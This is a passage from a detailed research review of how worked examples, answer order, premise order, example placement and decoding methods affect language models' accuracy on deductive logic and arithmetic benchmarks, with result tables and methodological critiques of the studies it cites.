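| text-davinci-001 | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |

Writing the explanation before the answer did not help the plain pretrained models, OPT and GPT-3, and it lowered OPT's score by 11 points. It raised text-davinci-002's score by 15 points, while writing the explanation after the answer raised it by 9. The model's own explanations cannot have caused that 9-point gain because they came after the answer, so the gain must come from the examples, which perhaps showed the model which pair of facts to connect. On the other two tasks, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another, answer-first examples scored within half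 a point of examples with no explanation. Ye and Durrett declined to draw conclusions about what made text-davinci-002 different, because OpenAI had not described how it differed from its predecessor.

They also checked whether the explanations on the two-hop questions matched the facts in the prompt and whether they supported the model's answer. When text-davinci-001 explained first, 72.8% of its explanations matched the facts and 64.8% supported the answer. When it answered first, 95.2% supported the answer but only 51.6% matched the facts, so the model often justified its answer with claims that didn't match the prompt.

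### Newer models told to answer first

Later studies mostly set the order with an instruction and no examples. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, asked four chat models to give either the option or the logic first. On 1,000 questions from LogiQA, the multiple-choice logic set, the order barely mattered:

| LogiQA accuracy | Answer first | Logic first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 72.4% |
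| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The individual answers were less stable than the totals. Gemini gave the same choice under both orders on only 65.8% of the questions, and Claude on 87.0%.

However, this is a weak test of answering first. The sample prompts that Xie prints ask the model to mark its choice in brackets at the end of the response, after the explanation. A model that reached a different answer while explaining could mark that one instead, so the steps could still affect the scored answer.

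Results in arithmetic are very different under a stricter format. For *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 problems that require finding several numbers hidden in a long passage and combining them by a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-tuned model, scored 91.8% when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it had to answer first.

A model asked to answer immediately may still write out its reasoning first. Of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, 16 had no safeguard against this. The team compared requested answers with forced ones, in which they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. Chain of thought improved the most accurate of their 36 models by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. Using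 forced instead of requested answers also reversed the measured effect of five examples in arithmetic. Studies that report little difference between the two orders may therefore have let the model reason first in both conditions. Ariel and colleagues add that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so an answer at the top of the visible reply may follow a long hidden chain of thought.

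Instructions can also reverse the order by accident. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials when a short prompt told it to work through the situation and the task first. When the same directions were part of a product's prompt of more than 60 lines, which included "Lead with specifics", it was correct in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then explained why the car had to be at the car wash. Jo attributes the errors to the conclusion-first order, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, and under the first profile no reply mentioned the car's location even after answering. The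 test used only one question and 20 trials per condition, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view and recommends telling models to answer first and then justify the answer. It argues that the instruction to justify comes before the answer, so it can still change how the model produces that answer. The 9-point gain from answer-first examples in text-davinci-002 fits this idea, but LaMDA's results don't.

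### When the answer forms before the steps

Steps written before the answer can affect it, but they don't always do so. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this by replacing a model's written steps with an ellipsis and asking for the answer again. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so the models evidently didn't need their written steps for most of these questions. Both exceptions were on questions about whether a sentence on sports is plausible, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers. However, replacing the steps with incorrect ones changed answers more often. On questions about anachronisms, incorrect steps changed more than half of every model's answers.

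Problems that need several dependent calculations seem to behave differently. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) tested multi-step arithmetic using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a value from a model's internal activations. The probes could predict the answer only once the model was writing the steps, and they could predict each intermediate value a few tokens before it appeared in the text. A long deduction is more like the arithmetic than the sports questions, since each hop needs the result of the last, but a one-hop problem with a familiar subject might not be.

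### Diffusion language models

Some language models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a fixed number of blank positions, called a canvas. At each step it predicts all the blanks together, keeps the most probable predictions and blanks out the rest. It can therefore fill in the end of a text before the beginning, so an answer at the top may not be the first part it fills in.

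Yu and colleagues gave their arithmetic problems to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch. They also ran a version in which LLaDA had to fill in its blanks from left to right.

| Accuracy on the hidden-number problems | Steps first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, usual filling order | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

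When the answer had to come first, the diffusion model LLaDA lost 12 points and Qwen, an ordinary left-to-right model, lost 62. Qwen still did much better than LLaDA when the steps came first, so diffusion has an advantage only when the answer must come first. The order in which LLaDA fills its blanks can't fully explain that advantage, because it lost only 17 points when it filled them from left to right. Training also matters. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the parameters of a left-to-right model, lost 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer first, compared with 67% for Qwen and a few percent for LLaDA.

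Yu and colleagues think LLaDA holds up because it settles difficult answers late. It settled the answer after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums, and after about 203 on the hardest formula. But it got only one of the 109 hardest problems right, so settling late did not help there.

Diffusion models can also settle the answer before the reasoning printed above it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token became permanent. On competition mathematics with a 512-token canvas, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of such responses from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. Restricting the model to fixing tokens near the leftmost blank raised accuracy with the same instruction to 83.2%.

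They then tested the effect of the answer's timing separately. On 640 multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a reserved slot for the answer, they either kept that slot blank until halfway through generation or held back a reasoning token that would have settled at about the same time. Delaying the answer scored higher than delaying the reasoning token, by 2.5 points on LLaDA-8B, 2.2 on its successor LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 on Dream-7B.

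Both diffusion studies use arithmetic, so they apply to deduction only by analogy. They suggest that the important factor is when a model fixes its answer, which in an ordinary model is determined by where the answer appears.

### Examples against instructions

Wei and colleagues and Ye and Durrett set the order through their examples, while Xie and Yu and colleagues set it through instructions. None of them made the two conflict, and there seems to be no published test that does. A test would need four prompts for each logic problem, pairing an example that puts the steps before or after the answer with an instruction that asks for either order. When the two disagreed, the position of the answer in the output would show which one the model followed, and the score would show how this affected accuracy.

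The nearest evidence concerns formatting. *IHEval* (2025) gave models a formatting rule in the system message, the part of the prompt that sets overall instructions, and then a conversation. Compliance with the rule fell from 79.6 to 68.9 when earlier turns from one side of the conversation conflicted with it, and to 59.5 when turns from both sides did. An earlier reply that breaks a rule works much like an example that breaks it, so examples could plausibly sometimes override an instruction about whether the answer comes before or after the steps. Base models should follow the examples even more.

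The order of the answer and the steps matters when comparing worked examples with a plain instruction to reason. If a researcher adds steps-first examples to a prompt with the instruction "answer immediately", they don't know whether the model is effectively being told to reason first or to answer right away.

### The order of the premises

The order of the question's own sentences also affects deduction. The premises of the Rex problem appear in roughly the order the proof uses them. A reversed version would read:

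> No pell is heavy. Every lim is blue. Every lim is a pell. Every zorb is a lim. Rex is a zorb. True or false: Rex is heavy.

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the premises had large effects, even though it doesn't change the logic and the model has the whole question before it writes anything. They generated problems with invented words and rules such as "If fum, then wozz", and gave each problem in five orders. Each proof needed 4 to 12 rules. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted only if the entire proof was valid. The prompts held no examples, only an instruction to derive the conclusion and say which premise each step used.

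They measured order by Kendall's tau. For each pair of rules, one checks whether they appear in the same order as in the proof:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs out of order) / all pairs

With 12 rules there are 66 pairs. Proof order gives τ = 1, the exact reverse gives −1, and a shuffle with 33 pairs each way gives 0. The results for 12 rules, with 200 problems per order, were:

| Valid proofs | Proof order (τ = 1) | Shuffled (τ = 0) | Reversed (τ = −1) |
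|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The most common mistake was usually inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to take the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they made up whatever fact it needed. GPT-4-turbo got 1.5% of proofs wrong by inventing facts when the rules were in proof order, and 10.0% when they were shuffled. Adding rules that the proof didn't need made the effect larger.

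They found a similar drop on 220 reordered GSM8K problems, where GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. That drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary reordering, because they searched for an order that made a model fail and based each rewritten problem on it. They did no such search for the logic problems.

Developers have since replaced all four models. The strongest had the smallest proportional loss, so the effect may well be smaller in current models, at least on problems of this length. In the arithmetic study that used probes, the order of the equations also made little difference to when the answer formed.

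Chen and colleagues used no worked examples, so their results don't show whether one would help with shuffled premises. The choice of example would probably matter. In an example with its premises in proof order, the next rule on the list is always the right one, which could encourage the habit that causes the errors. An example with shuffled premises would show the model how to search the list for a rule that applies.

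### Position and sequence of the examples

Examples usually come before the question, but a chat prompt has several places for them. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, put the same five examples at the start or end of the system message, or before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, none of them formal logic. Putting the examples at the start of the system message worked best on average, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU it beat a prompt with no examples by 18 points. Results were least stable when the examples came after the question, and smaller models were the most sensitive to where the examples went.

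Their GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Moving the examples from the start to the end cut the share of improved predictions from 42% to 11% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Cobbina and Zhou suggest that larger models respond differently to position. They also report that more than 90% of GSM8K predictions changed for nearly every model and position. Strong models get most of these questions right, so their final answers can hardly have changed that often, and the measure probably also counts changes in wording.

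Evidence is mixed on whether the order of examples within the block matters. Verma found a 34-point spread across five orders on MMLU. But *D.Va* (2025), which presents a method for choosing examples, compared ordering them from least to most useful, the reverse, and randomly, and Llama-3.1-8B scored between 75.2% and 75.4% each time. Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K varied by only about 0.4 points across five random orders.

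Wei and colleagues found one exception, on the coin-flip task, which has two possible answers. Using one writer's worked steps, the model scored 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points across different orders of the examples. They suspect that several examples in a row with the same answer push the model towards repeating it. Most deduction tests also have only two or three labels, so a prompt that ends in three "True" examples could bias the model towards "True".

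The order of easy and hard examples in a prompt may also affect accuracy. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B examples of two simple tasks and of a task that combines them, in four orders, including ones with the combined examples first, in the middle or last. Accuracy on the combined task differed drastically between orders. Order could matter just as much in a logic prompt that mixes one-hop and five-hop examples, and a study that uses only one order cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of the examples themselves.

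## Pretrained models given worked proofs

Worked examples should matter most to models that have only been pretrained. In September 2022, Saparov and He ran an early experiment on worked proofs with six OpenAI models, including one that had only been pretrained, the original GPT-3.

### How the problems are built

Saparov and He's program generates a chain of three to ten categories, in which every member of one category also belongs to the next. It gives the categories invented names such as "wumpus" and attaches properties to some of them. It then picks a starting point, moves one, three or five hops up the chain, and turns the result into English premises, a true-or-false question and a worked proof.

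The program also removes a shortcut found in the Rex problem. Only one sentence in that problem mentions being heavy, "No pell is heavy", so a model could answer False just by finding it. When Saparov and He left such shortcuts in, text-davinci-002 got nearly every label right, so they added a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unconnected category, such as "Every fim is heavy".

The experiments varied the number of hops, the kind of category, and whether the premises followed the order of the proof or its reverse. Some problems used invented categories, some used real categories in true chains, such as cats and carnivores, and some used real categories in random chains, which produced false premises such as "All mammals are cats".

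Every prompt contained eight worked proofs, generated with the same settings as the problem that followed them. Each of the 48 experiments used 400 problems, so a score near 50% is accurate to about 5 points either way.

### Checking each step

Because the sentences come from a simple grammar, a program can translate a model's proof back into logic. "Rex is a lim" becomes lim(rex), and "every lim is a pell" becomes ∀x (lim(x) → pell(x)). The program then checks whether each sentence follows from the premises and the earlier steps, and sorts it by three properties:

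- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens, the only rule in the worked proofs. "Every zorb is a pell" is only broadly valid, because it needs another rule that joins two general statements. "Every lim is a zorb" is invalid.
- **Atomicity.** An atomic step takes one application of the rule. A step that skips a hop is not atomic.
- **Utility.** A misleading step, such as "Rex is blue", has premises that belong to the correct proof and a conclusion that does not. It can still be strictly valid and atomic.

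Saparov and He call a step canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and part of the correct proof. They scored proofs by four standards, the strictest allowing only canonical steps and the most lenient also allowing skipped hops and broadly valid steps. The most lenient standard agreed best with label accuracy, which suggests that models that gave the right answer had usually found an acceptable proof.

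### What eight worked proofs achieved

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. Accuracy rose with size among the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did about as well as its instruction-tuned relative, text-davinci-001, or slightly better.

Text-davinci-002 did well on proofs of one and three hops. With five hops, invented categories and the premises in reverse order, it wrote a valid proof for 54.5% of problems, which Saparov and He describe as chance. That description somewhat understates the result, because guessing gets half the labels right but doesn't produce a valid five-hop proof. When the categories were real and the premises true, accuracy did not fall between three and five hops, because the model could skip steps by using facts about animals learned in pretraining.

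Its individual steps were mostly good. In the five-hop problems with invented categories, 93.2% were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. (These add up to slightly over 100%. Saparov and He also give 93.2% as the share of canonical steps, which can't be quite right if some strictly valid steps were misleading.) Failures usually began with a misleading step. In one problem, the model had to show that Alex is not hot. It correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus, and one premise was that no dumpus is hot. Instead of using that premise, it followed the chain of categories to its end, made up the claim that numpuses are jompuses, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered True.

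One wrong turn can ruin a long proof. If a model took the wrong branch one time in ten at each of five forks and never recovered, it would finish only 0.9⁵ = 59% of its proofs, even if every step it wrote was valid. Text-davinci-002 sometimes recovered, but less often the longer it had been off the correct path. Smaller models' first error was more often an invalid or skipped step.

The experiment provides limited evidence about worked examples because every prompt contained eight correct proofs, so we don't know how any of the models would have done without them. The one model that succeeded was already instruction-tuned on data that OpenAI had not disclosed, which might have included worked deductions. GPT-3, which was only pretrained, performed at chance even with the eight proofs, though they may have helped it somewhat.

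### Deduction and model size

Belcak, Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models*, tested eleven open models, from 117 million to 66 billion parameters, with no examples and with three solved examples that gave answers but no steps. They used RuleTakers, a set of yes-or-no questions about short lists of facts and rules, where anything that doesn't follow counts as false. One example had the answer "Yes", one had "No" and the third was chosen at random. To avoid format problems, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" or "True" and to "No" or "False" as its first token.

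| Accuracy | Stated facts, no examples | Stated facts, three examples | Up to three hops, no examples | Up to three hops, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, 0.56 billion | 56.8% | 49.0% | 56.6% | 51.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 35.2% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| Bloom, 3 billion | 53.1% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 51.7% | 38.5% | 51.2% | 52.1% |

Without examples, these models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even on facts stated in the prompt. With examples, GPT-2 XL and OPT scored far below 50% on stated facts. A model that didn't understand the question would score about 50%, so the examples must have systematically pushed these two towards wrong answers.

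Belcak and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models, with examples only. The largest, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.5, scored 76.3% on stated facts and 62.4% on questions of up to three hops. Examples had a clear effect on the format of answers. The three smaller OpenAI models consistently wrote "Yes" or "No" when given examples, but without them tended to add more facts or ask another question. Size alone did not predict the scores of the open models, and the smallest Bloom model beat all the larger ones. The study's main weakness for our purposes is that the models had to answer in one token, so it measures the effect of bare examples but not of worked steps.

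*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, some pretrained and some instruction-tuned, on an extension of PrOntoQA that covers six deduction rules. Each prompt contained eight worked proofs, or three for GPT-2 models because their prompts can't exceed 1,024 tokens, followed by a conclusion to prove. There were 100 problems per rule.

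Even very small models did well on single steps. SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, proved 68% of the modus ponens problems. These have only two premises, such as "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus", so the proof has no wrong branch to follow. The smallest GPT-2 failed on that problem. It repeated both premises in the style of the examples, then wrote "Wren is a sterpus" again instead of concluding "Wren is transparent".

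The models differed more on harder rules. On proof by cases, GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) scored 0% and an instruction-tuned OpenELM model (1.1 billion) scored 53%. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) scored 0% and an instruction-tuned Stable LM 2 model (1.6 billion) scored 22%. Hsiao and Dutta conclude that reasoning improves sharply at about 1.6 billion parameters. They found a similar jump on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 19.6% for GPT-2 XL to 43.0% for Stable LM 2.

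The evidence for a threshold is weak. The models on either side of the gap differ in more than size. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and was given three examples, while the Stable LM 2 model is years newer, was instruction-tuned and was given eight. Some smaller models also did better than a threshold would predict. A pretrained OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 41% on proof by cases, for which the threshold is supposed to be about 1.1 billion.

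An unusual software setting may also have affected the scores. Hsiao and Dutta set the repetition penalty to 0.0001 to stop models from returning empty text. In the library they used, a value below 1 favors tokens that have already appeared, and a value this small practically limits the model to words from its prompt. That probably helped on these problems, because the prompt contains nearly every word the proof needs. Hsiao and Dutta, too, did not test the models without examples before training them further, so their results show how well models of different sizes use worked proofs but not how much the proofs help.

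### Current pretrained models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a current pretrained model on a deduction benchmark both with and without worked proofs. One reason may be that pretrained models are awkward to test. Cheng and colleagues mostly avoided them because the models' outputs were unstable.

The closest logic study is *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tested base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma families on syllogisms, arguments with two premises about categories. None of the prompts it describes includes a worked example. The problems cover 24 forms of argument. Fifteen are valid in modern logic, and the other nine are valid only if a category has members. For example, inferring from "all unicorns are hairy animals" that some hairy animals are unicorns is valid only if unicorns exist. Qwen3-8B's base model could partly tell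 the two groups apart. The Llama and Gemma base models often answered "invalid" by default, even for the fifteen valid forms. Two or three examples that include both answers might correct this, but the idea would need testing.

For a direct comparison we have to turn to calculation. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested eight base models on GSM8K with no examples and with eight, and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, with no examples and with one. They counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The results for the four largest models were:

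| Questions solved | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

One worked example added 9 to 16 points on MedCalc. On GSM8K, where three of the four models were already near 100%, eight examples made little difference except for Llama3-70B. The MedCalc gains may not carry over to deduction, because a medical example may supply a formula the model doesn't know, whereas a logic problem like Rex's already contains everything the solver needs.

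The four smaller models are harder to judge. On GSM8K, the effect of examples ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 17.2. Their MedCalc scores seem to contain copying errors. Without examples, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM and Llama base models have identical scores in six of the seven question categories. The scores of Qwen3-0.6B with one example match those of Qwen3-8B without examples in all seven.

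Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models rely less on examples than instruction-tuned ones do. But they required JSON output from the instruction-tuned models only, and they generated the 20 attempts differently for the two kinds of model. Either difference could have made the tuned models look more dependent on examples. By contrast, in *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing from examples, while some base models gained more than 10 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of both kinds.

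### Steps without examples

Even when worked examples raise a pretrained model's score, the model may have been able to write the steps all along. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, tested this by changing the decoding method. They gave pretrained models a bare question after "Q:" followed by "A:", with no examples and no instruction to reason. Greedy decoding usually produced an immediate answer, often a wrong one. Their alternative, CoT-decoding, works as follows:

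1. Take the ten most probable first tokens, not just the top one.
2. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete outputs.
3. Choose the output in which the model is most confident of its final answer.

Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, p₁ − p₂, averaged over the answer's tokens. On the Rex problem, the most probable first token might be "True" and a less probable one "Rex". An output that starts with "Rex is a zorb" could easily continue into a proof.

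One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, immediately answered $60, with a confidence of 0.029. When it started from its tenth-ranked first token instead, it worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994. In the first 100 questions, 88% of the most confident outputs contained reasoning steps.

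CoT-decoding raised the accuracy of the pretrained PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. The accuracy of the pretrained Mistral-7B rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Since the prompt contained no method to copy, Wang and Zhou argue that the models already had the ability and that prompts mostly bring it out. The results are good evidence for this in grade-school mathematics, but they don't show that decoding can replace a prompt, because telling PaLM 2 Large to reason step by step gave 75.1%.

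The gains were smaller on longer problems that were closer to deduction. Wang and Zhou tested PaLM 2 Large on coin flips and on Web of Lies, in which a chain of statements about who lies determines whether the last person tells the truth.

| PaLM 2 Large | Greedy decoding | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 94.0% |
| Coin flip, 3 rounds | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Coin flip, 4 rounds | 48.0% | 55.0% |
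| Web of Lies, 3 statements | 76.0% | 87.0% |
| Web of Lies, 4 statements | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Web of Lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |

Most of these tests had only 100 problems, so a single gain of 4 to 7 points could easily be chance, although all six scores rose. On the longer problems the model wrote out steps but lost track of which way up the coin was or who was lying. Wang and Zhou think worked examples play more of a "teaching" role here, because the examples show the model how to record the state after every step. The examples may still be eliciting an existing ability, if the model could already handle each step and only needed a prompt to keep a record.

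Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got large gains from newer models with a different decoding method. The method repeatedly picks a random point in the output, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. It aims to sample outputs in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, so an output twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, rose from 49.8% to 70.6% on 500 MATH problems, not far below the 74.0% it reached after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Sharpening the probabilities one token at a time gave 62.8%. The full method generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, and Karan and Du tested it on mathematics, code and science but not on logic.

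Sampling many proofs may help less on long deductions. Saparov and He had text-davinci-002 write 40 proofs for each of 100 five-hop problems, with eight worked proofs in the prompt, and kept the proof with the highest total probability. Of the proofs kept, 56% were valid, compared with 54.5% under greedy decoding. On the problems it got wrong, the model tended to give the incorrect proof a higher probability than the correct one, so choosing the most probable proof would usually select the mistake.

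## Instruction-tuned models on logic benchmarks

Several groups have tested instruction-tuned models on deduction with and without examples, which nobody seems to have done for current pretrained models. Compared with a plain instruction to reason (C0), worked examples (Ck) raised the scores of many models released up to 2024, sometimes by more than 15 points, but they did little for the strongest models tested in 2026.

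### A survey from 2024 and its appendix

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues reviewed published results on chain of thought. Among 4,642 papers from three conferences, they found 110 that compared it with answering directly, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results.

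The same study also examined why writing out steps helps with logic. Models translated each problem into formal statements, then either worked out the answer from those statements or passed them to Z3, a program that solves logic problems. The translation alone accounted for little of the gain. Writing out the working helped more, and using Z3 helped even more in most cases. Steps seem to help mainly because they let the model keep track of what it has already derived, such as "Rex is a lim".

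These results mostly come from prompts without examples. In an appendix, Sprague and colleagues repeated the tests on ten of the models with few-shot prompts, and concluded that examples had little effect on which tasks benefit from chain of thought. That is a different question from whether examples help. Their tables contain all four accuracies for the deductive part of ContextHub, the logic set with the labels "True", "False" and "Neither", so we can check. These are the averages over the ten models on the higher of the two difficulty levels they used:

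| | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | D0 = 38.8% | Dk = 42.3% |
| Steps before the answer | C0 = 48.5% | Ck = 66.5% |

On ContextHub's deductive problems, adding worked examples to a plain instruction to reason raised the average score by 18.0 points on the higher level and 11.9 points on the lower. On the higher level, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 45.0% to 90.2% and Llama 3.1 70B from 50.0% to 82.6%, while Llama 2 7B stayed at about 35%. This large effect is easy to miss in averages that include other tasks. On ContextHub's abductive problems, which ask the model to work back from an outcome to its cause, examples raised the average by 0.9 points on the higher level and reduced it by 2.7 on the lower.

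It is less clear why the examples helped so much. With only an instruction to reason, nine of the ten models scored between 45% and 53% on the higher level, even though their sizes ranged from 7 to at least 72 billion parameters. With examples, the same nine scored between 55% and 90%. The narrow range without examples suggests a shared obstacle, possibly the label "Neither". Three solved problems could show a model when that is the right answer on this test. Bare examples could show this too, but they added only 3.5 points, perhaps because a model that has to answer at once may be unable to use the information. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

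### Examples with and without steps

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test the steps more directly in *JustLogic*. Their benchmark covers propositional logic, the logic of "if", "or" and "not". A program builds arguments from seven forms, including modus ponens, and fills them with randomly chosen sentences about the world, producing premises such as "If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus." The model has to say whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. They ran 1,050 test questions with no examples, with three examples that apparently showed only answers, and with three that showed the reasoning.

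| Accuracy on JustLogic | No examples | Three examples, answers only | Three examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.8% | 41.8% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 58.3% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models scored 7 to 16 points higher when the examples included steps than when they didn't, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the steps. The results without examples are harder to compare with the others, because that prompt told the model to perform logical reasoning and listed the seven argument forms, but apparently neither asked for written steps nor ruled them out. Naming the forms seems to have mattered, because when Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the list from the prompt with worked steps, three of the models lost 2 to 6 points, though GPT-4o gained 2.

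Even with worked steps in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered "Uncertain" to 67.7% of the questions, when that was correct for 34.9%, and it recognized only a quarter of the true statements. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark. The statement in an "Uncertain" question usually doesn't appear in the paragraph, whereas the statement in a "True" or "False" question does. A simple rule that exploits this, and looks for negating phrases to separate "True" from "False", scores 79.6% without any reasoning, which is higher than all four models. Part of any gain from the examples might therefore come from learning this shortcut.

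### Few-shot prompts on four logic tests

Zhou and colleagues ran four logic benchmarks and concluded that few-shot prompting consistently outperforms a plain instruction to reason, which they call chain of thought. They used 1,100 FLD problems with proofs of up to 19 steps, the 203 FOLIO test questions, 390 of the longer problems from Multi-LogiEval, and 500 five-hop problems from PrOntoQA.

| | FLD | *FOLIO* | *Multi-LogiEval* | PrOntoQA |
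|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 53.0% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, instruction to reason | 54.1% | 69.5% | 76.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 58.3% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 31.7% | 54.7% | 40.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction to reason | 29.3% | 50.7% | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot | 41.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 46.6% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 90.6% |
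| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction to reason | 50.4% | 65.5% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 53.2% | 68.5% | 61.3% | 91.1% |

The prompt names are a little misleading. All three prompts asked the model to end with a marker for proved, disproved or unknown. The "direct" prompt added no other instruction and did not forbid reasoning, so it isn't strictly a zero-shot direct prompt. The few-shot prompt contained proofs and also told the model to think step by step, which makes it few-shot chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many proofs it contained.

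Few-shot prompting beat the plain instruction in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions are Llama's, and they are too large for the improvement to be called consistent. Llama gained 11.7 points on FLD and 14.8 on Multi-LogiEval, but lost 4.2 on FOLIO and 14.9 on PrOntoQA. The FOLIO loss is about nine questions, which could easily be chance. The PrOntoQA loss is too large to explain that way, and it left Llama at about the accuracy of guessing between the test's two labels.

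Llama's two drops may be partly unrelated to reasoning. The scoring may have left out some few-shot outputs, perhaps because they were unreadable. Llama's few-shot scores of 46.5% on 203 questions and 48.9% on 500 would mean 94.4 and 244.5 correct answers. Its few-shot score on *Multi-LogiEval* doesn't match a whole number of correct answers either, while its scores on these tests without examples all do. The prompt that Zhou and colleagues print also offers "unknown" as an answer. PrOntoQA has no such label, so if they used the same wording there, Llama could lose points by choosing it.

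Llama's gain on FLD may not come entirely from better deduction. Of the 1,100 problems, 500 are provable, 500 are disprovable and 100 are neither. Even with the examples, Llama scored below the 45.5% that a program would get by always answering "proved". It improved at every proof length, including the longest proofs of 16 to 19 steps, where its score rose from 19.5% to 32.0%. But a model that wrongly answers "unknown" too often can improve just by answering "proved" or "disproved" more often.

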